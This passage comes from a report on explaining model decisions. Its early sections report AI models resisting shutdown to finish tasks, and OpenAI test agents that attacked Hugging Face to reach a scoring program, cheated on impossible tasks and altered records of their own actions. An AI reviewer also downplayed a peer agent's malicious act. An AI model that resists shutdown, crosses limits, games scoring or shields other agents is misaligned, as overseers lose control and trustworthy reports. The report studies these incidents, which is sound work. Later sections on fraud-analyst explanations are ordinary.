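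| Instructions say that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also erase the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all of the roughly 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the 7% in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

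The last version separates the two explanations best. A model that valued survival for its own sake should resist a shutdown whether or not its work was finished, but a model facing conflicting instructions should resist only while work remains. If Gemini had even a 1% chance of resisting in each such run, the probability of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be about one in 23,000. The third version is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once, ranking the instructions and telling the model to keep asking for the next problem.

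Gemini may also not have treated the threat as real. Among the runs in which it failed to comply, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of those without advance notice and 89% of those with it. The researchers compare this to someone in an escape room who hears that taking a key will end the game early and assumes the announcement is part of the puzzle. They conclude that the experiment doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival but is too noisy to measure one.

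Some readers of the post thought the researchers had drawn the wrong contrast. A model might resist being switched off because it has worked out that it couldn't then finish its task, yet still obey a sufficiently clear order. These readers find that worrying because the same reasoning would apply to almost any goal. Their explanation predicts the same results as ambiguous instructions in every row of the table, so more runs of the same versions could not distinguish the two explanations. One reader proposed a better test, in which the conflict is with a goal the model acquired in training. Rajamanoharan and Nanda expect resistance to be stronger in that case. They disagree with their critics mainly about how much safety a clear order can provide, since a user can add an order to the instructions but can't so easily remove a trained goal.

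Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and over 100,000 trials. Several models still subverted a shutdown at times to complete a task, depending on how clearly the instructions were worded and where they appeared.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines their reasons. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had written and done, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged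 without permission.

The transcripts make it improbable that the agents thought they had permission, which would have been an innocent explanation. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found no case in which one concluded that it was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

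Knowing that the agents recognised a limit does not explain why they crossed it. To find their motives, METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason that each one gave:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their work, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
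| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the system that their task had told them to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels overlap, with an average of almost four per agent. When the model had to name a single main reason, it chose the scoring program for about 60% of agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR warns that these two reasons are hard to tell apart, because an agent might read earlier attempts to learn how the program scored them. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

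The test's design helps explain the agents' interest in scoring. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks. These agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. A broken test can explain why agents wanted to cheat, but not why they were willing to attack another company once they recognised that it was out of bounds.

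Another possible explanation is that the agents influenced one another. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. So they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The low counts for assignments and for helping others don't rule this out, because an agent that joins an activity others have already started may not write down that they influenced it.

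Investigators could test these accounts by rerunning the same agents with only solvable tasks, with an accurate explanation of the scoring, or without contact with one another, and comparing how often they attack outside systems. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal OpenAI model that METR could not query, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. METR also agreed to leave out the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

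OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting, but it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

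### A model's reasoning as testimony

Like a customer's own account, a model's written reasoning is better evidence when the writer had nothing to gain by shaping it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to alter the record of their actions, and METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. The agents did not seem to try to alter their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. If so, a developer that began to reward innocent-looking reasoning could make it much less useful as evidence.

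If an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, that is strong evidence that it did not think the attack was permitted, because otherwise it would have had little reason to write that. METR's searches also found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but this is weaker evidence because the searches may have missed examples and an agent can act on something it never writes down.

The agents' reasoning consisted of clipped fragments, some of which METR could not interpret, and there was far too much of it for three people to read. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy replied that the first review might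 have made the action sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the action.

For now, written reasoning is most useful for suggesting an explanation that investigators can test by other means. Gemini's reasoning suggested that it resisted because of the unfinished maths problems, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda could change the instructions and see whether the resistance disappeared. The reasoning of OpenAI's agents is good evidence that they recognised the attack as out of scope, but weaker evidence of which motive mattered most, since nobody outside OpenAI has been able to remove a motive and rerun the agents.

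## Checking whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

Analysts may like and understand an explanation but still decide no better than they would with the score alone. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions analysts make with and without it. Few have done this with working analysts.

### What a fair test needs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) lists four requirements for evaluating explanations. The participants must be people who do the job, the task must be one they normally do, and the data must come from the place where the system will run. The comparison must also isolate the effect of the explanation and include enough cases to detect it.

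It is easy to choose the wrong comparison when testing whether explanations help. In a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists were better at spotting patients at risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model's risk estimate and a SHAP explanation of it. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't test the anaesthetists with the estimate alone, so the whole improvement may have come from the estimate.

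Researchers often ask volunteers to predict a model's output from its explanation, or to rate how helpful the explanation was, because testing people on the actual task is more expensive. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither measure predicted how well people did the actual task.

At the invented bank, 92.6% of flagged accounts do not belong to mules, so if half the accounts in a test did, analysts could score well by being far more suspicious than they should be at work. The measure of success should reflect how much harm each mistake does, since missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer are rarely equally bad.

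### Three analysts and a balanced sample

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model approves the safest payments and rejects the riskiest, and the analysts decide the rest.

The researchers compared LIME with two attribution methods for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values quickly for such models, and TreeInterpreter follows a case through each tree and credits the features that change the prediction along the way. For each payment, the analysts saw the six features with the largest attributions, shown in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

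The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the payment data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each kind of explanation added. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score and between 57% and 60% with the explanations. The average decision took 60 seconds with the data alone, 45 with the score and 43 to 50 with the explanations.

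The explanations seem to have partly offset the harm the score did to analysts' decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. TreeSHAP did best, at 8.7 percentage points above the score alone. The published figures imply a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points for that gain, without correcting for having tested three methods at once.

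The three methods often highlighted different features. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their features for the same payment, and LIME included the same feature in 90% of its explanations. Yet the analysts' accuracy hardly depended on which method's list they saw, so they may not have relied on the lists much.

### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but with payments they had not seen before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. Each condition had 500 payments, and the analysts could escalate a doubtful one to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers also added two control conditions. In one, the "explanation" listed randomly chosen features, and in the other it listed irrelevant details, such as the number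 of cents in the price.

To measure success, the researchers estimated how much of the retailer's possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would lose. With the values they chose, this "percent dollar regret" is:

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The 4 stands for the sale itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a legitimate payment loses half of the sale on average and a tenth of the future purchases, for a total loss of 0.8 times the sale. The 3 is an estimate of the total harm from a fraud, based on conversations with the analysts. Approving a 100-dollar fraud therefore counts as much as blocking 375 dollars of legitimate payments. The researchers counted escalated payments as correct decisions but added ten minutes to the time for each.

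| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 s |
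| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 s |

The score saved 28 seconds per payment. The share of payments that analysts escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. At ten minutes per escalation, that drop would account for about 22 of those seconds. The explanations did not significantly improve regret, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. Random features and irrelevant details did about as well as the real explanations. The researchers tried many other values for the costs in the formula, and none produced a significant difference in regret.

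*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals for the analysts' regret: 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP, 8.1% to 11.9% with TreeInterpreter and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. These intervals imply that TreeSHAP could have lowered regret by up to about 2.4 percentage points or raised it by up to about 3.4. The experiment therefore found no evidence of a benefit, but the data are still compatible with a one-fifth reduction in the retailer's losses.

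The study could also have missed some harm, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP, and the 90% interval for this change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 2.

Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, although the difference may be due to chance. The analysts could tell that the random and irrelevant lists were poor, and rated their information as worse with these lists than with the payment data alone. But they didn't escalate more payments as a result. A bank that chose an explanation method by asking its analysts how sure they felt could easily pick one that doesn't improve their decisions.

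### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference in accuracy between the studies is simple arithmetic. These analysts approve most payments, which makes them look bad when half the payments are fraudulent. Accuracy depends on the fraud rate as follows:

accuracy = fraud rate × share of frauds caught + (1 − fraud rate) × share of legitimate payments approved

We can take the two shares that Jesus and colleagues measured and work out what accuracy they would give at a fraud rate of 15%:

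| Shown to the analysts | 2021, half fraudulent | 2021, recalculated for 15% | 2022, 15% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

After this correction, the two studies agree to within three points in every row except the one for the score alone, where they differ by ten. So the apparent benefit of explanations in 2021 came from the analysts' poor results with the score alone. Those results may have been partly bad luck, as that condition covered only 200 payments. The analysts may also have done worse because the queue had over three times the usual share of frauds. In that case the recalculation is only approximate, because it assumes they would have treated each payment the same way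 in a normal queue.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. If the analysts had approved every payment in 2022, their accuracy would have been 85%, higher than in any condition. But their regret would have been about 13%, worse than in any condition, assuming frauds and legitimate payments had the same average value.

### What three analysts can show

The three analysts were the retailer's entire staff for this work, so the experiment is good evidence that these explanations would not have helped its team much at the time. Other companies can learn less from it. If explanations helped half of all fraud analysts, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none of three randomly chosen analysts benefited. Having the same three people review more payments would make their results more precise, but it wouldn't show whether explanations help other analysts.

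The analysts also went through the conditions in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. They saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations, and the random and irrelevant lists last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations, which would make these controls look better than they should.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense, while another described double-checking each one. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments, and said that at work they would get regular feedback on their mistakes. With that feedback, they might learn to use explanations better. The experiment covered only payments for which the model's confidence was low, and explanations might be more useful when the model's confidence is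 high but its prediction is wrong.

In another test, Martin and colleagues replaced the analysts with machine-learning models. They trained each model to predict fraud from the information that analysts had seen in one condition, then measured its regret on 500 payments. Regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% without an explanation, with widely overlapping intervals. This fits the earlier argument that an attribution adds no evidence for someone who already has the inputs and trusts the score appropriately. A company could run such a test before taking up its analysts' time, but it can't show whether a short list of features helps a busy person find the relevant information.

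### Choosing what analysts see

Selecting the right information for analysts may help them more than explaining the score. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that learned from simulated investigations to pick out the information most relevant to a security alert. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with all the information on screen and four with only the assistant's selection. With the selection, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

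Participants seem to have had SHAP explanations in both conditions, so the experiment tested the selection of information, not the explanations. They made 34 correct decisions out of 52 without the assistant and 45 with it. Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions were on one type of alert, a low-confidence false positive, which nobody classified correctly without the assistant. Each condition had only one alert of this type, so most of the gain depends on a comparison of two particular alerts.

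When participants could switch between the selection and the full information, accuracy went back to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so participants may have been tired. Experienced analysts might also make better use of the full information. Singh and colleagues leave tests with professionals to future work.

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency. The analysts used a tool that ranks past sexual offences by how likely they are to have the same offender as a new one. It shows five features behind each prediction, such as the distance between the crimes and similarities in how the offender behaved. The researchers tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks over 16 sessions with real cases.

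The analysts looked at all five features, but most often at the reference number that let them find the case in other databases. They also opened a table of the offenders' recorded behaviour 279 times, nearly always to compare the new offence with a single candidate. They rated the tool easy to use but were less sure that it was useful. During the study, participants pointed out that one chart displayed incorrect data, which suggests that analysts who can consult the underlying records will sometimes catch a faulty display.

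The study had no comparison condition and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the tool led to better decisions. Because every list contained at least one crime that really was linked to the new offence, the researchers could have counted how often analysts found it with and without the features displayed.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

An explanation can do harm if it persuades an analyst to accept a mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations led people to trust a biased model. Written explanations from language models could make this problem worse, because they can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

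In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, investigate 60 payments from a synthetic dataset. Half were fraudulent, and a classifier had given all of them middling scores. For each payment, the language model could look up the payment itself, the classifier's score with its main SHAP attributions, the accounts' other payments, and the most similar known fraudulent and legitimate payments. It then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write down its reasons.

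The language model was right in 39 of 60 cases (65.0%), while treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). The verdicts differed in eight cases, where the language model corrected two of the classifier's errors and introduced six new ones. Eight cases are too few to establish that the language model made decisions worse, because a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time if corrections and new errors were equally likely.

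In all eight cases that the language model got wrong, the classifier's score indicated fraud, but the language model answered "not fraud" because the payment more closely resembled a legitimate example. One of these payments, of 411,566.70, went to an account that had started empty and had received money from nine different senders. The language model's output described this as possibly suspicious and the classifier's score of 0.677 as the strongest evidence, but its answer was still "not fraud". It escalated none of the 60 cases.

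Sharma concludes that a plausible rationale is not evidence of a better decision. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how often analysts would have believed the wrong rationales, because none took part. Llama 3.3 is also old by 2026 standards. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot if it also wrote more convincing rationales.

### No test of causal accounts

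A limited search found no experiment in which analysts received a causal account of a flagged case instead of a feature attribution. Researchers have tested whether causal methods find the right root cause, mostly in software and simulations, but apparently not whether seeing the result improves people's decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also did not test counterfactuals, comparisons with similar cases, or other types of explanation.

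A causal explanation might help analysts more than a list of features because it gives them something to act on. For the invented account, the analyst would know to find out who sent the 9,000 pounds. But a wrong causal explanation could also do more damage. An analyst who reads that the inflow caused the outflow may stop looking for a recording error, whereas a list of features leaves that possibility open. An experiment is needed to show which effect is larger.

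### A test that a bank could run

Suppose the invented bank wants to know whether adding a causal account to the score helps its analysts. It could run the following test:

1. Collect past flagged accounts in their natural proportions, with 7.4% mules, that the participating analysts have never seen. The investigators who decided the outcomes should not have seen the explanations, or the outcomes may favour them.
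2. Let the analysts practise with both displays, the score alone and the score with the causal account, and give them feedback on their mistakes.
3. Assign accounts to the two displays at random. Have every analyst alternate between the displays in short blocks, so that practice and tiredness affect both equally.
4. Offer the same options as at work, including escalation and requests for more records. Ask which of the four explanations seems most likely.
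5. Decide in advance how much each mistake costs. Dollar regret counts an honest customer only as lost business, so the bank should add the harm to people it wrongly restricts or accuses.
6. Include a separate set of accounts with deliberately wrong explanations, and count how often analysts notice.

If analysts make better decisions with the causal account, the bank can repeat the test with causal accounts taken from other customers' cases. If decisions improve just as much with these, the content of the explanation made no difference.

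The number of accounts depends mainly on the mules, because they are rare. If analysts catch a share p₁ of the mules with one display and p₂ with the other, the number of mules needed per display is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that analysts catch half of the mules they review with the score alone, about the same share as in the fraud study of 2022:

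| Share of mules caught with the explanation | Mules per display | Flagged accounts per display |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,563 | 21,100 |
| 60% | 385 | 5,200 |
| 65% | 167 | 2,250 |
| 70% | 91 | 1,230 |

The bank has 10,790 flagged accounts, enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 60% but not from 50% to 55%. It could save work by including more mules than usual, as Jesus and colleagues did with frauds, but its analysts might then behave differently than they normally do.

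These numbers apply to a fixed team. If the bank wants to know whether the explanation would also help analysts it hires later, it has to allow for differences between people. The uncertainty in the average improvement then has two parts:

variance = τ² / k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

Here k is the number of analysts and τ is the standard deviation of the improvement across analysts. To detect an improvement of 15 points, the square root of the variance must be no more than about 5.4 points. If τ is 10 points, the first term alone contributes 5.8 points with three analysts, so no number of accounts would be enough. With 12 analysts it contributes 2.9 points, and the bank needs about 235 mules, or 3,170 flagged accounts, per display. At ten minutes per account, that is 88 hours of work for each analyst. The formula slightly underestimates the sample needed when there are few analysts,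 so adding a few more would be a sensible precaution.

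## Writing an explanation that another person can judge

After the analyst has finished with the invented account, a colleague may have to decide whether to restrict it, and a year later an auditor or a judge may have to decide whether the restriction was fair. They can rely only on what the analyst wrote down. If that is a score of 95 and a list of two factors, they can't tell whether the 9,000 pounds arrived or whether anyone considered a car sale as an explanation.

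### What the record needs

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| What the score measures, and how often flags are right | A reader may take 95 out of 100 for a 95% probability of guilt, when only 7.4% of the invented bank's flagged accounts belong to mules. |
| The attribution, with its reference | The same inflow gets 50 points against an ordinary week and 0 against customers who also received a lump sum. |
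| Checks on the records | The score and the attribution treat a false value like a true one. |
| The causal account, with its assumptions | A reader who knows an assumption can test it, for instance by looking at how fast customers spend real windfalls. |
| The rival explanations, with evidence for and against each | Leaving an explanation out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. |
| What is unknown, and what would change the conclusion | The next person knows what to look for and doesn't mistake a guess for a finding. |
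| Who can correct the record, and how | Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to dispute its figures, so the errors stayed. |

Sarpong and Commey have worked out the attribution part in detail. Their survey ends with a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard:

- For the question, state the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, and the reference.
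- For the method, state how it treats absent inputs, which combinations or path it uses, which mathematical properties it satisfies, and how large its approximation error is.
- For the evidence, report a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

One sanity check replaces the model's learned parameters with random values and computes the attribution again. If the attribution hardly changes, it did not reflect what the model had learned. A common measure of faithfulness changes the inputs slightly and compares the model's response with the response the attributions predict.

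The checklist doesn't have to take long to complete. Sarpong and Commey fill it in with a single paragraph for a credit-risk model with 14 inputs. In the last entry, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the attribution understates their joint effect. Without this warning, a loan officer who saw a small number beside each might conclude that income hardly mattered.

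An auditor also needs these details because a developer can manipulate the results of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Slack and colleagues, who showed how to train a model that discriminates on real cases but appears fair in LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations. The model behaves differently on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that those methods use.

The checklist covers only the attribution, however. An analyst could complete all ten items for an account whose payments belong to someone else.

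### The record for the invented account

The table shows a list of top factors beside a full record of the invented case. By this point the customer has confirmed both payments and shown the analyst the messages from the fake employer.

| Part | Top factors only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 out of 100 | 95 out of 100. The score measures how closely a week's payments resemble those of past mule accounts. It is not a probability of guilt. Of the accounts we flag, 7.4% belong to mules, about half of them knowing. |
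| Attribution | Large inflow +50, quick outflow +40 | Against an ordinary week for this account (score 5): inflow +50, quick outflow +40. Of these 90 points, 60 arise only because both happened together. Against customers who received a lump sum and kept it (score 25): inflow 0, quick outflow +70. Exact Shapley values, with absent inputs taken from the reference. |
| Records | Nothing | The account opened with 600 pounds, so it needed at least 7,500 more to send 8,100. The customer confirms both payments. We have not yet asked the sending bank to confirm the amount. |
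| Causal account | Nothing | The inflow accounts for about 86% of how unusual the outflow was. This assumes that customers pass on 9,000 pounds as readily as ordinary income. If they rarely do, the speed needs its own explanation. Our causal graph leaves out the reason for the payments. |
| Knowing mule | Nothing | For: fraud victims have reported the payee. Against: the customer has messages offering a job as a "payments assistant". Our estimate is 11%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, depending on how many knowing mules could show such messages. |
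| Deceived mule | Nothing | For: the reports about the payee, and the messages. Against: the customer could have written the messages afterwards. |
| Other explanations | Nothing | Lawful event: most flagged accounts have one, but the payee's record and the job messages count against it here. Cheated buyer: would explain the payee, but not the messages. Recording error: unlikely, since the customer recognises both payments. |
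| Unknown | Nothing | Who sent the 9,000 pounds, and when the customer received the messages. Messages created after our first call would point to a knowing mule. A complaint that the customer made to the police before our call would point to a deceived one. |
| Decision and correction | Nothing | Hold further payments and warn the sending bank. We have not found that the customer acted knowingly. A colleague who did not work on the case will review it in 14 days. The customer can dispute any fact above, and the reviewer can change the record. |

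The 900 pounds left over from the payment are not listed under either kind of mule because they do not help to tell the two apart. A deceived "payments assistant" would keep a fee just as a knowing mule would.

A bank could not write this much about all 10,790 flagged accounts. If the analyst clears a customer, one line naming the receipt that settled the matter may be enough. The full record is worth the time before the bank restricts an account or accuses anyone. Because writing takes so long, some banks and researchers have used language models to write the explanations.

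### Narratives at OCBC

OCBC first showed its analysts the mule score with a SHAP chart. According to Zhang and colleagues, the analysts found the charts slow to interpret, partly because they had to know how the model defined each feature. The bank therefore added a language model that turns the attribution into a few sentences.

The language model receives the score and the ten features, out of 280, with the largest SHAP values. For each feature, it also receives the customer's value, the direction of the effect, and the median and 90th percentile among all cases. It is instructed to cite only these features, not to speculate, and to return a list of red flags with reasons.

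Independent evaluators, who did not know which model had written which text, scored the narratives from 1 to 5 on 20 alerts:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausible as a mule pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable in a write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

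OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, the fastest and most accurate of the three models, although it left out more of the important signals than Qwen did. The most common errors across the three models included exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money.

These scores describe the texts. The evidence that the narratives help analysts comes from feedback sessions, where analysts said the narratives took less effort to use than the charts. Zhang and colleagues did not time the analysts or compare their decisions with and without narratives. A higher share of alerts was confirmed under the new system, but the bank replaced its old rules at the same time, so the increase is not evidence that the narratives in particular helped.

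All 20 alerts in the test also concerned confirmed mules, so the test can't show what the language model writes about an innocent customer. The prompt may bias the model against such a customer, because it casts the model as a specialist in detecting mules and asks for suspicious patterns, with no field for evidence of innocence. If someone had sold one car and bought another, the model might well write, "The customer received thirty times the usual income and sent most of it to a new payee within a day." That would be accurate, but it would leave out the car sale and purchase that explain the payments.

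### From "contributed" to "caused"

Sarpong and Commey list three claims that they have seen in published papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. An attribution supports none of these without further assumptions. In a chart, a bar of +40 at least looks like a piece of arithmetic. In prose the writer has to choose a verb, and small changes of wording make very different claims:

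| Sentence about the invented account | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The quick outflow added 40 points to the score, compared with an ordinary week. | A correct attribution |
| The quick outflow caused the high score. | A query to the model, which here gives a score of 25 without the quick outflow |
| The quick outflow makes this customer a higher risk. | Data showing that, among similar customers, those who forward money quickly are more often mules |
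| The customer moved the money quickly to avoid detection. | Evidence of what the customer intended |

One narrative that Zhang and colleagues publish shows how easily a text can reach the last of these levels. It mentions a recent surge in transactions, five open accounts, and an "entity" that has been around for over 32 years, then suggests that these could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. "Attempt" is a claim about intention, which a list of SHAP values can't support. The 32 years may also be the customer's age, the most influential feature in OCBC's model overall, rather than the age of an account.

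An analyst later confirmed this customer as a mule. That doesn't vindicate the sentence, because OCBC's label can cover people whom a fraudster deceived.

People do this too. Zhang and colleagues observe that older customers tend to get higher scores, and suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment. That is possible, but the SHAP values would look the same if the police and the bank instead investigated older customers' accounts differently.

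A bank could guard against this with a style rule that any sentence supported only by an attribution must be about the score. Writers would need evidence from outside the model to use words such as "caused", "attempted" or "in order to".

### Requiring citations and testing them

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, place stricter limits on what the language model can write about money-laundering alerts:

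1. A program collects the relevant bank policies, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier.
2. The language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It has to cite items for its claims, and it lists supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence.
3. The program rejects the text if a cited item does not exist or if an amount or date doesn't match, and the model tries again.
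4. The program changes a fact that the model called important, or removes an item it cited, and runs the model again to see whether the recommendation and reasons change to fit.

The researchers compared the full system with a language model that had no retrieved evidence, and with one that had the evidence but skipped the last step:

| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With counterfactual checks too |
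|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited item contains the facts mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Adjusts properly when a key item disappears | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were really suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

Most of the improvement in citations came from giving the model evidence to cite. The counterfactual checks helped most with the removal test, which removes a cited document and checks whether the model's reasons change. If they stay the same, they were not based on that document. Even the full system failed this test about a quarter of the time.

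The last row shows why valid references are not enough reason to trust a text. Nearly all of the full system's citations were valid, yet 47% of the alerts it escalated were not suspicious. A valid citation shows that a fact is in the file, but not that the conclusion follows from it. For example, "The account sent 8,100 pounds within a day, so the customer is laundering money" could cite a real transaction and pass every check on amounts and dates.

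The counterfactual checks have a similar limit. A set of rules or a simple scoring model determines whether a change should have altered the recommendation, so passing a check shows only that two models give the same result.

Torres and colleagues used synthetic data, including past cases that a program had summarised, and no investigator reviewed the texts. They acknowledge that expert review would be a stronger test. Their separate list of contradicting and missing evidence is probably the feature most worth copying, since OCBC's format has no place for it. But the published results don't show how often the model found contradicting evidence when it existed.

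### Adding the account's own baseline

An explanation is easier to check if it compares the customer with their own past. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* proposes sending analysts a package with each alert that contains:

- the three features with the largest SHAP values;
- how far the account has departed from its own behaviour on those features over the previous 30 days;
- whether an autoencoder and an isolation forest also found the activity unusual.

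The 30-day comparison is useful because the customer could confirm or correct a statement like "This account usually receives 300 pounds a week and received 9,000", but could not do so with "inflow: +50". However, a 30-day history would leave out last year's car sale or an annual bonus, which could show that lump sums are normal for this customer.

The other detectors support the alert less than they seem to, because they use the same transactions as the main model and their agreement is not independent evidence. In the paper's tests, fewer than 1% of the isolation forest's alerts were laundering. An analyst who reads that two systems "corroborate" the alert may become more confident with very little reason.

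The package is meant to go directly into reports to Rwanda's Financial Intelligence Centre. If a report presents a SHAP value as a reason for suspicion, the company will pass its confusion on to the authorities. The package is still a proposal, and the paper includes no tests of it with analysts.

### What the law requires and forbids

Legal duties to explain mostly concern how an organisation reached its decision, and do less to make it show that the information it relied on is true.

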